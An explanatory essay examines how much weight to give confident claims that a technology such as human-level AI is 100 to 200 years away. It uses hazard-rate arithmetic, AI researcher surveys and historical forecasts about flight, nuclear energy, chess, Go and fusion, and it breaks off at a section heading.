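# How reliable are confident claims that a technology is 100 to 200 years away?

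## What does it mean to say that a capability is 100 to 200 years away?

Long-range technology forecasting estimates when a capability that does not yet exist, such as commercial fusion power or human-level artificial intelligence (AI), will first appear. Many forecasts look ten or twenty years ahead, but some experts confidently place a capability a century or two away. They have made a good number of these claims about human-level AI, which roughly means AI that can do everything people can do.

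Two such claims appear in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), for which the editors asked ten technologists and writers for their views. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected human-level machines to take "well over 100 years", and "Maybe many hundred years". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected them to take "two to four centuries" unless engineers first emulate the brain by building a working copy of one in software. In that case, he expected computers to match the brain's abilities within about a century. In the same issue, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029.

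A claim that a capability is 100 to 200 years away mixes a date with a degree of confidence, and the following terms separate the two. The *arrival date* is the year in which the capability first exists, under a stated definition. The *horizon* is the time from a forecast to the date it concerns, so a 2017 forecast about 2117 has a horizon of 100 years. Hardly anyone who says "150 years" means one particular year, so a *date distribution* expresses the belief better. It gives a probability to every possible arrival date, including "never". Its *median date* is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the capability arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, like the chance that a person aged 80 dies before turning 81.

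*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides a distribution of dates for human-level AI, based on a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. For each timing question, a respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, which is a smooth curve, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance that machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. So a forecast with a median date 93 years away can still give a one-in-ten chance of arrival within 14 years.

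### From years to hazard rates

Suppose a speaker says "100 to 200 years" and means a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the capability arrives before year 100 and a 5% chance that it arrives after year 200 or never. The chance that it doesn't arrive in the first century is then 95%. If h is the average yearly hazard over that century, then (1 − h)^100 = 0.95, so h is about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,950 a year.

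Over the second century, the chance of still being without the capability has to fall from 95% to 5%, a factor of 19. Solving (1 − h)^100 = 1/19 gives an annual hazard h of about 2.9%, or 1 in 34, which is some 57 times the hazard in the first century. Hanson's "two to four centuries", read as the same kind of interval, has the same ratio, but the period of low hazard lasts two centuries instead of one.

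The size of the jump depends heavily on how sure the speaker is. In the table, half of the probability outside the window goes to "earlier" and half to "later or never".

| Chance of arrival between years 100 and 200 | Average yearly hazard, first century | Average yearly hazard, second century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29% | 1.1% | about 4 |
| 80% | 0.11% | 2.2% | about 21 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 2.9% | about 57 |
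| 98% | 0.01% | 4.5% | about 450 |

These are averages, and the hazard need not jump at year 101. But if it rises smoothly, arrival in the early decades is even less likely. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on year 150, with the same 5% tails, the chance of arrival in the first fifty years is about 1 in 2,000.

A constant hazard, by contrast, cannot produce a confident claim that a capability is 100 to 200 years away. If S is the chance of getting through one century without the capability, the chance that it arrives in the second century is S − S², which is never more than 25%. Putting more than a quarter of the probability between years 100 and 200 therefore implies a higher hazard in the second century than in the first. The surveyed researchers' forecasts imply a nearly constant hazard, at 0.75% a year to reach 10% by 2037 and 0.74% a year from there to 50% in 2116. Their median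 date is about a century away, as it is for many confident sceptics, but their near-term hazard is about fifteen times what the 90% interval allows.

So anyone who makes this claim confidently needs a reason to think the technology almost certainly won't arrive in the next hundred years but will arrive fairly soon after that. A tunnelling engineer can make this kind of prediction because she knows the length of the tunnel and the speed of the drill, so she can rule out both finishing next week and a delay of decades. To do the same for an invention, someone has to know roughly how much work remains and how fast people will do it, over a period longer than any career.

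In a September 2019 interview, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson distinguishes the median wait, the mean wait and the chance of arrival per unit of time. If the mean wait is 200 years and the chance per year is constant, he notes, the chance of arrival next year is 1 in 200. He thinks that figure is too high, because progress in most fields comes in many small steps and experienced researchers can tell that they are "not almost there". When steps are small and steady, a long project takes perhaps 10% more or less time than expected. These grounds better support the claim that the capability won't arrive in the next century than the claim that it will arrive in the century after. According to AI Impacts' summary, Hanson also concedes that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI requires. Someone who knows that a goal is not close has grounds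 to think the chance of reaching it now is low, but may still have no basis for predicting when it will be reached.

"Well over 100 years" has no end date. If Brooks meant it with 95% confidence, the chance of the capability arriving must be about 0.05% a year for the first century, but it could be anything in the second. If it stayed at 0.05% indefinitely, the median arrival date would be about 1,350 years away. His "many hundred" is compatible with a date roughly that distant.

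Hanson later committed himself to less than his 2017 answer suggests. In the early 2020s, he gave a median date of roughly 2150, with "wide uncertainty", for a machine that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain (*When will computers be smarter than humans?*). He was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years, and would bet on it. A constant hazard with that median gives about a 15% chance in the first thirty years, so being "pretty sure" may require little or no rise in the hazard. The centuries in his 2017 answer also applied only if brain emulation failed, a condition that is easily omitted when he is quoted. Someone who gave emulation even odds would have to put half the probability within "a century or so".

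### Estimate, missing path or advice

Someone who says a technology is "150 years away" may be giving a careful estimate, or may mean "I know of no path to it" or "we don't need to worry about it". Brooks is a useful case because he has said things that fit each of these meanings at different times.

A claim that a capability is 100 to 200 years away can be scored as a forecast only if it is meant as a considered estimate. Events *resolve* a forecast by showing it to be right or wrong, and enough resolved forecasts reveal the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Things to which a well-calibrated person gives a 90% probability happen about nine times in ten. One forecast about the year 2200 cannot show calibration, so readers fall back on the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases.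 The base rate depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases they choose as comparable. Considered estimates and dismissive figures of speech do not belong in the same reference class.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel that run to 1 January 2050 and can be checked against events. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, repeats his promise to review them every January. His date for human-level AI is looser. The futurist Martin Ford asked the people he interviewed for his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence* to name a year for it. Eighteen did and five declined, according to the text made available by Packt, the book's publisher. Kurzweil's 2029 and Brooks's 2200 were the earliest and latest answers, which Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*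 (2018) gives as 11 and 182 years away.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, posted in May 2019, Brooks wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) He argues that the slow progress of driverless cars should push everyone's dates back, but he gives no calculation for choosing 2300 over 2200. Moving the date by a century without a calculation suggests that the figure stands for "very far". The choice still affects the average of the eighteen guesses, which was 2099 and would have been more than five years later with 2300 in place of 2200.

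"I know of no path to it" describes present knowledge. In another essay, Brooks compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of 1910 and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A hundred years of improving aeroplanes would not get anyone there, and somebody had to invent rockets. The hundred years in this comparison is how long people might go on improving the wrong machine. The right one could be invented in ten years or in three hundred without contradicting him. A forecast would also need an estimate of how often inventions of that size occur, which the argument does not include.

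People can also use a large number of years to close a discussion. Wei (2014), in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quotes Brooks as calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Three years later Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that he had no qualms, since the world will have changed beyond imagining by then and there is "no point in qualming". His advice about what deserves attention may be good, but it does not follow from the date alone. Hanson, who gave an equally distant date in the same issue, answered that people without qualms about so large a change "really aren't paying attention".

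Hanson thinks it is too early to build a research field around the dangers of AI, and compares the attempt to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. But he told AI Impacts that if the hazard were half a percent a year, "I guess we better do something". He also thought a few people, perhaps a dozen, should always be checking whether the time had come. His advice depends on the hazard in the next few years and on what early work could achieve, neither of which can be worked out from a median date.

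### How the definition changes the date

IEEE Spectrum asked Brooks when computers would be "as capable as the brain", but he answered about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Consciousness may be much harder to achieve than capability, or a machine might acquire it early without anyone noticing. There is no agreed test for it, so his forecast could remain unsettled however capable machines become. For machines as intelligent and as conscious as dogs, Brooks allowed 50 to 100 years. In the same pages, the psychologist Gary Marcus thought that machines able to read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people could be 20 to 50 years off. The two differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they were forecasting different things. However, Brooks did not give an earlier date when the wording changed to human-level AI, for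 which he gave Ford the year 2200.

The surveys of AI researchers allow a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues put differently worded questions to random subsets of the same pool. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. In both cases, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. Respondents answered in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates.

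| Survey round | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2022, AI researchers as a group made a "100 to 200 years" claim. Their median estimate was 142 years for machines doing every job and 38 years for machines doing every task. A year later, the median for jobs had fallen to 93 years. The two events should happen close together, since a job is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

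Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may have pictured physical work, or thought about adoption despite being instructed otherwise. Hanson, who had noticed the same pattern in an earlier survey, thinks the earlier dates are the overconfident ones, because people who think abstractly about something distant neglect messy details. The figures are consistent with both his explanation and the more mundane ones.

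Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Some respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being able to do every task. Others gave the probability for a set number of years ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the median was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues have no evidence that either method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

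By late 2026, whether AGI was still in the future could depend on how it was defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and 4% said that nobody can build it. The sample is small, and the agreement of a fifth of it is weak evidence that AGI exists. Even if the 22% were right, Brooks's 2017 forecast would stand, because the poll's definition leaves out consciousness.

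## Which confident predictions of a technology's date have failed, and in which direction?

Forecasters, including people who built the technologies, have predicted some dates that were too early and others that were too late. We can check predictions for aeroplanes, nuclear reactors and computers that beat the best players at chess and Go because all of these now exist. Commercial fusion power does not exist yet, but several of the dates predicted for it have passed. These failed predictions are famous because the errors were large, so they cannot show how often confident forecasters fail, but they help show how well-informed people arrived at bad dates.

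### Flight

Wilbur Wright wrongly predicted that people would not fly for a very long time, even though he was working on a flying machine himself. He and his brother Orville had finished their second season of gliding in August 1901. They had broken the distance record with a glide of 389 feet, but their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the opposite way when Wilbur twisted the wings to turn. The brothers went home thinking they might give up.

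Accounts differ on how long Wilbur Wright predicted it would take for men to fly. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection of dated quotations, quotes a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which he recalled telling Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* words the remark slightly differently. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he had predicted that men would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying, "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly." The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints Orville's version beside Wilbur's.

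All these accounts date from after the brothers had succeeded, when a gloomier prediction made a better story. Mississippi State University suggests that such phrases become more exaggerated over time. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" describe roughly the same wait, and both come from Wilbur himself. "A thousand years" is probably an expression of disgust, whether Wilbur said it in 1901 or Orville said it later. The forecast is therefore best read as about fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, two years and four months after the prediction.

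Wilbur's mistake came largely from bad data. The brothers had designed their wings using air pressure tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. When their glider performed worse than the tables predicted, they could not tell whether the fault was in their design, the tables or a standard coefficient used with them. That autumn they built a six-foot wooden wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes in little over two months. They used the results to design their next glider, which worked. In December 1902 Wilbur wrote to a friend that they planned a larger machine, and that if all went well "the next step will be to apply a motor".

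Sixteen months after predicting that flight was fifty years away, Wilbur Wright had moved on to the next step. In August 1901 he had taken a fault in the published data as a sign of how hard flight was, and he could not have known that he would be able to correct it by Christmas. He also made the forecast soon after a bad summer. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written the standard history of flying machines, watched the same glides and told the brothers that nobody had ever done better. He urged them not to stop, because it would be a long time before anyone else came as close to understanding the problem. If the brothers had believed Wilbur's forecast and given up, flight might have come later, closer to the date he predicted.

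*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an unsigned editorial in the New York Times of 9 October 1903, is the most quoted of the bad predictions about flight. Two days earlier, a machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac. The writer argued that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. A flying machine "might be assumed" to need one million to ten million years of combined work by mathematicians and mechanics. These figures are exactly a thousand times those for the birds. The writer's only explanation for the difference was that a bird tries to fly, whereas a machine is passive matter.

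The editorial's figure of ten million years was part of a dismissal, although people often quote it as an estimate. Some of the claims about human-level AI in the previous section are also dismissals with numbers in them. The editorial includes a joke that Langley's pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere, and it ends with the advice that "effort might be employed more profitably" elsewhere. In a transcription of the whole editorial, the writer complains about the weight and strength of "organic materials", but Great Aviation Quotes has "inorganic materials", which fits the argument better. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville wrote in his diary that the brothers had started assembling their aeroplane, which flew 69 days later.

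Scientists with stronger qualifications than the editorial writer also compared machines with birds. Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history at the University of California, argued in 1888 that no flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds and that no engine would ever match an animal's muscles. He concluded that a flying machine was impossible because it would weigh at least three hundred pounds with its fuel and engineer. His premise about engines was the weak one. Simon Newcomb, a leading astronomer, wrote in September 1901 that carrying even one man through the air at will required "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". In October 1903 he asked how a pilot who slowed down could ever land without wrecking his machine. The Wrights had been landing gliders undamaged on sand at twenty miles an hour since 1900.

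Le Conte and Newcomb gave no date, but H. G. Wells did in a 1901 book. He wrote that a successful aeroplane would have flown and landed safely "long before the year a.d. 2000, and very probably before 1950". Wells was a novelist with no experience of gliders, and he based his forecast on the number of capable people already experimenting, including Langley, Lilienthal and Chanute. His forecast was consistent with the aeroplane's arrival in 1903 because he gave a latest date and a degree of confidence instead of a single year.

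Pessimism was common around 1900 partly because earlier optimists had been wrong. Sir George Cayley, the English engineer who worked out the basic principles of the aeroplane, was "perfectly confident" in 1809 that flying would soon carry families and their goods at up to 100 miles an hour. In 1890 a writer in the New York magazine The Engineer suggested that it would soon be possible to try a flying machine. The magazine's editors replied in a note that people had been saying so for at least a century and there was still nothing approaching a flying machine. They were right about the earlier predictions, but the first flight came thirteen years later. Early failed predictions show that the optimists were unreliable, but they do not show how much work is left.

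People continued to underestimate aircraft after the first flights. In a paper read to a scientific meeting on 30 December 1903, less than two weeks after the Wrights flew, Chanute said that aeroplanes would be fast and useful for sport but were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He reasoned that a design's weight grows with the cube of its dimensions while its wing area grows only with the square, and that engines would burn too much fuel for long journeys. In a 1906 book about life a hundred years ahead, T. Baron Russell thought airships were "not very likely" to be more than "a sort of vast toy" for at least the next hundred years, because nobody could abolish air resistance. By 1919 aircraft had fought in a world war and were carrying paying passengers between London and Paris. Chanute's scaling law was correct, but engineers got round it with better engines, stronger materials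 and higher speeds.

### Atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy is also famous as a failed prediction, although it contains no date. Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, so he knew the subject as well as anyone. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each successful collision released far more energy than the proton had carried, but almost every proton missed, so the apparatus consumed much more energy than it released.

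Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in The Times and, by his own account, was annoyed by it. He said decades later that he thought of a way around the difficulty while crossing a London street. Protons mostly miss because the nucleus repels them, but it does not repel neutrons, which have no charge and were discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep going without a beam. Szilard applied for patents on this chain reaction in 1934, before he knew of any element that would sustain it.

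At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. On 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. It produced about half a watt that day, hardly enough to count as a source of power. An experimental reactor in Idaho generated the first usable nuclear electricity in December 1951, so the wait was eighteen years if only usable electricity counts.

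Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on what he was dismissing. The Times reported that he spoke of "the transformation of the atoms", while the New York Herald Tribune reported "these atoms". If he meant the light atoms in the experiments he had just described, he was right, since firing protons at lithium has never become a source of power. If he meant nuclear energy in general, he was wrong to treat the state of knowledge in 1933 as permanent. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately took the possibility more seriously and had advised Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, to keep an eye on it. If so, the public remark was partly meant to discourage speculation, and it is weak evidence of the probability Rutherford would have given if asked.

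Visible progress towards a nuclear reactor was unusually uneven, with very little from 1933 to 1938 and a great deal in the next four years. In the first period nobody could have measured progress, because nobody had found the reaction a reactor would use. Szilard spent part of that time investigating elements that turned out to be useless. Once experimenters had shown that uranium splits and releases spare neutrons, building a reactor became a large engineering project with a fairly clear route, and wartime governments paid for it.

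### Chess and Go

AI researchers misjudged chess and Go in opposite directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and his colleague Allen Newell had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic by using rules of thumb to pick promising steps, much as people do, and they expected the same approach to work for chess. In 1967 the best chess program played like an ordinary club amateur. A computer did not beat the world champion in a match until 11 May 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by two games to one with three draws (*Be Afraid*, Washington Examiner, 1997).

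Deep Blue also won by a different method than Simon had expected. It combined moderate chess knowledge with a search of about 200 million positions a second. No computer of the 1960s came close to that speed, so the date depended on decades of hardware improvement that Simon's argument had left out.

In 1965, two years before his chess forecast was due, Simon made a much larger claim, that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they were not. He was again generalising from programs that solved well-defined puzzles, in which the programmer supplies the rules and the goal. Most human work comes without set rules or a set goal, and much of it involves handling objects. Simon's two forecasts are sounder evidence about forecasting than most famous quotations, because they are well documented, in a 1958 paper and a 1965 book, and are not hedged apart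 from the clause about the rules of chess.

A prediction about computer Go erred in the other direction, putting the date too late. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why the same methods would not work for Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who loved the game, said it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat people at Go, and possibly more. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than nineteen years later.

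Two technical arguments supported Hut's forecast. First, a chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster in Go. Second, a program can roughly score a chess position by adding up the value of the pieces, but Go has no comparable formula because all the stones are alike and one new stone can turn a surrounded group into a winning one. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and said a program would have to "play smart like a person".

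The speed problem could not justify a century by itself. According to The New York Times, a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue, looking seven moves ahead for each side, would take a year and a half to choose a single move. Cutting that to three minutes requires a computer about 260,000 times faster, which is eighteen doublings. If speed doubles every two years, that would take 36 years, until the early 2030s. The other sixty-odd years had to come from the problem of judging positions, because a fast search is no use to a program that cannot tell which positions are good. Nobody had a rate of progress to extrapolate for that problem, so by "a hundred years" Hut meant, in effect, that he could see no way to do it.

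For almost a decade, events seemed to support Hut's forecast. A later New York Times article, reproduced in ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002), reported that no computer had got beyond the level of a casual player. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, a program beat a fairly weak amateur in 2003 with a handicap of nine stones, which is an enormous head start. In 2006 programs were still improving, but more slowly than before, and the best algorithms could not make much use of faster processors. Someone checking Hut's forecast that year, nearly halfway to AlphaGo, would have found little reason to shorten it.

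The change came from Monte Carlo tree search, a different way of judging positions. The program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. Scoring a finished game is easy, so the program doesn't need a formula for judging a half-finished one. The method also made faster hardware useful again, because a faster computer can play out more games. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published ten years after Deep Blue's match, reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players.

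People who worked on these programs gave much shorter dates than Hut, though they too were sometimes wrong by many years. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Hsu got the date right, but he had expected the machine to rely mainly on brute force, as Deep Blue did. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the best in the world, told Wired in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions, and it took two. In January 2016, DeepMind's paper in Nature described beating a professional on a full-sized board as a feat people had thought was at least a decade away.

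AlphaGo added deep neural networks to tree search. According to a follow-up by the reporter of the 1997 article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the program learned from millions of human moves and then improved by playing against itself. This gave it a trained sense of which moves and positions were promising, which Fotland and Hut had said was missing. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* argues that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no genuinely new insights, only older neural-network methods, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware. Coulom, who predicted ten years, therefore misjudged how well existing methods would work together. Hut made his forecast before tree search existed in this form and before anyone had trained neural networks on that scale.

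Hut was right that search alone would not be enough and that a program would need something like a feel for patterns. His mistake was to assume that this feel came only with human-like intelligence. A forecast can fail in this way, because a capability turns out to need less than people supposed. In 1997 the reporter had written that victory at Go would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". After AlphaGo won, he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told him that the program recognised patterns only on Go boards, could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where a person needs a few.

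Hut admitted in 2016 that he had been "way off, clearly". His original wording, "may be a hundred years", was hedged, but many retellings drop the hedge. He was a fan of the game, and the article does not report any date from Fotland or the other programmers it quotes. The reporter ends with a joke about a Taiwanese foundation's offer of $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer expired in 2000, and Go programmers, the reporter wrote, were hoping for an extension of "another century or two". This joke should not be counted as a second expert forecast.

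### Fusion power

Fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, is the best-known case of a technology whose predicted date keeps moving later. In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's atomic energy programme, presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted there that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades". He had reason to be optimistic, since fission had gone from a laboratory discovery to a working reactor in four years, and the United States had already set off a fusion explosion in 1952.

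But the comparison with fission was misleading. A fission reactor works at ordinary temperatures once enough uranium is in the right arrangement. A fusion reactor has to hold a gas of charged particles, called a plasma, at many millions of degrees for long enough to produce more energy than it loses. The plasmas of the 1950s escaped from the magnetic fields meant to hold them, in ways that theory had not predicted. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma, but they withdrew the claim within months because the particles they had detected came from another process.

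How late Bhabha's forecast was depends on what counts as fusion power. The Joint European Torus, a machine in Oxfordshire, briefly produced substantial controlled fusion power in 1991, sixteen years after his deadline. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much from the grid as the pellet released. If the standard is a power station that sells electricity, the forecast is more than fifty years late and has still not come true.

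Limited funding explains part of the delay in fusion power. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan with several schedules, each tied to a budget. With the largest budget, a demonstration power plant would operate around 1990, and with the smallest it might never be built. Congress did not fund the faster schedules, so the missed 1990 date does not refute the plan's prediction. People tend to remember the date and forget that it depended on funding, just as they drop Hanson's condition about brain emulation.

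Missing budgets don't explain all the construction delays, however. ITER, the large international fusion experiment in southern France, was originally scheduled to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2024 its managers announced that research operations would begin in 2034 and full-power experiments with fusion fuel in 2039. Even then, ITER will not generate electricity. Private companies have set earlier dates. Helion, an American firm, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. As of October 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity to a grid.

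These failed dates are a good reason to distrust the next date that a fusion project announces for itself. But they don't justify confidence in any particular later date, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that fusion must be another fifty years away. The Engineer reasoned that way about flight in 1890.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Most of these forecasts can be set beside the outcome. Rutherford is missing from the table because he gave no date.

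| Forecast | Capability | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight | About 50 years | 2 years |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy | Up to 20 years | 36 or 67 years, depending on the definition |
| Simon, 1957 | World chess champion | Up to 10 years | 40 years |
| Simon, 1965 | Any work a person can do | Up to 20 years | More than 60 years |
| Hut, 1997 | Beating humans at Go | 100 years or more | 19 years |

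The long forecasts were too long and the short ones too short. Part of this pattern reflects which errors are possible and when they can be detected. Nobody can show that a hundred-year forecast made in 1997 was too short until 2097, but a program like AlphaGo could show at any time that it was too long. A ten-year forecast can be too long by at most ten years, but too short by any amount. So the table cannot show that distant forecasts are generally too cautious.

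The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but does not accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered.

Clarke used Newcomb's view of flight as an example of a failure of nerve. By October 1903 Langley had flown large steam-powered models, Wilbur had published an account of his gliding, and light petrol engines were on sale. The aeroplane needed no new metal or force. Rutherford's remark, read broadly, is a failure of imagination, because nobody knew in 1933 that uranium would split. But he had less excuse than that suggests, because Szilard, working from the same facts, saw within weeks what kind of reaction to look for.

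Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years was neither a failure of nerve nor a failure of imagination, the two kinds Clarke describes. Wright had plenty of nerve, and he lacked correct data more than imagination. Clarke's scheme assumes that the known facts are true, but at the edge of a field some of them usually aren't. Predictions about Go fall between the two kinds, and moved over time from failure of imagination towards failure of nerve. In 1997 the necessary method did not yet exist. By 2014 the components of AlphaGo were available, but a leading programmer still thought the job would take another decade.

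A reader can catch a failure of nerve before the predicted date arrives by checking whether any premise of the argument actually rules the invention out. Le Conte's argument about birds fails this check because it depends on an unsupported claim about engines. The same check would not have revealed fission in 1933. At most, a reader could have noticed that Rutherford's argument covered one kind of reaction, and that physicists had found the neutron only the year before.

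Clarke's categories also cover only people who expected too little. Simon and Bhabha had plenty of nerve and imagination, and their predictions were decades too early. Each had seen one hard problem solved and assumed the next would be about as hard. Simon went from proofs in logic to chess and then to all human work, and Bhabha went from fission to fusion. Hut drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. He had seen a method that succeeded at chess fail completely at Go, and he judged how much progress was still needed from that failure.

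## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been when someone scored them?

A few researchers have taken the predictions they could check from a set of old documents and counted how many came true. This gives a success rate, which a list of famous failures cannot, because such a list includes only forecasts that were badly wrong. The success rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%. Some subjects are easier to predict than others, but much of this spread comes from the researchers' different rules for deciding what had come true.

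### Fewer than half came true

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and even that count is generous because it includes some predictions that were not yet settled. Forecasters with general technical expertise were at most slightly more accurate than others, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. By that measure, Rutherford's expertise in nuclear physics gave his audience no extra reason to believe what he said about its future.

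Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better or worse than predictions of change. A claim that a capability is 100 to 200 years away is partly a prediction of no change, because it implies a century without the capability. Most imagined inventions fail to appear in any given decade, so such predictions look safe. But the denials on record may mostly concern inventions that were close enough to argue about, since people seldom deny in print something that nobody is proposing. The New York Times, for example, ran its editorial on flying machines because Langley had just tried to launch one.

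In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known books of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each expert marked every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters were thinking), with 3 meaning "not yet". About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average mark of 2 or better, which counted as a pass.

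The experts gave some of their best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home. They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached much more than half. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, so forecasters could extrapolate, but they had no such trend to work from for hibernation.

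Albright's explanation covers capabilities that follow from a measured trend, so forecasts about human-level AI do not belong in the 80% group just because it would run on computers. Hut's forecast about Go was also about computers, and it was wrong about judging positions, a capability for which nobody had a trend.

*The Year 2000* is also one of the few long-range forecasts where readers can compare the forecasters' confidence with their results. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser doesn't think they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", or between about 17% and 83%. If those were less likely, each of the first hundred innovations must have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener should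 then have expected more than 83 of the hundred to come true, but the actual number was about 45.

### What counts as coming true

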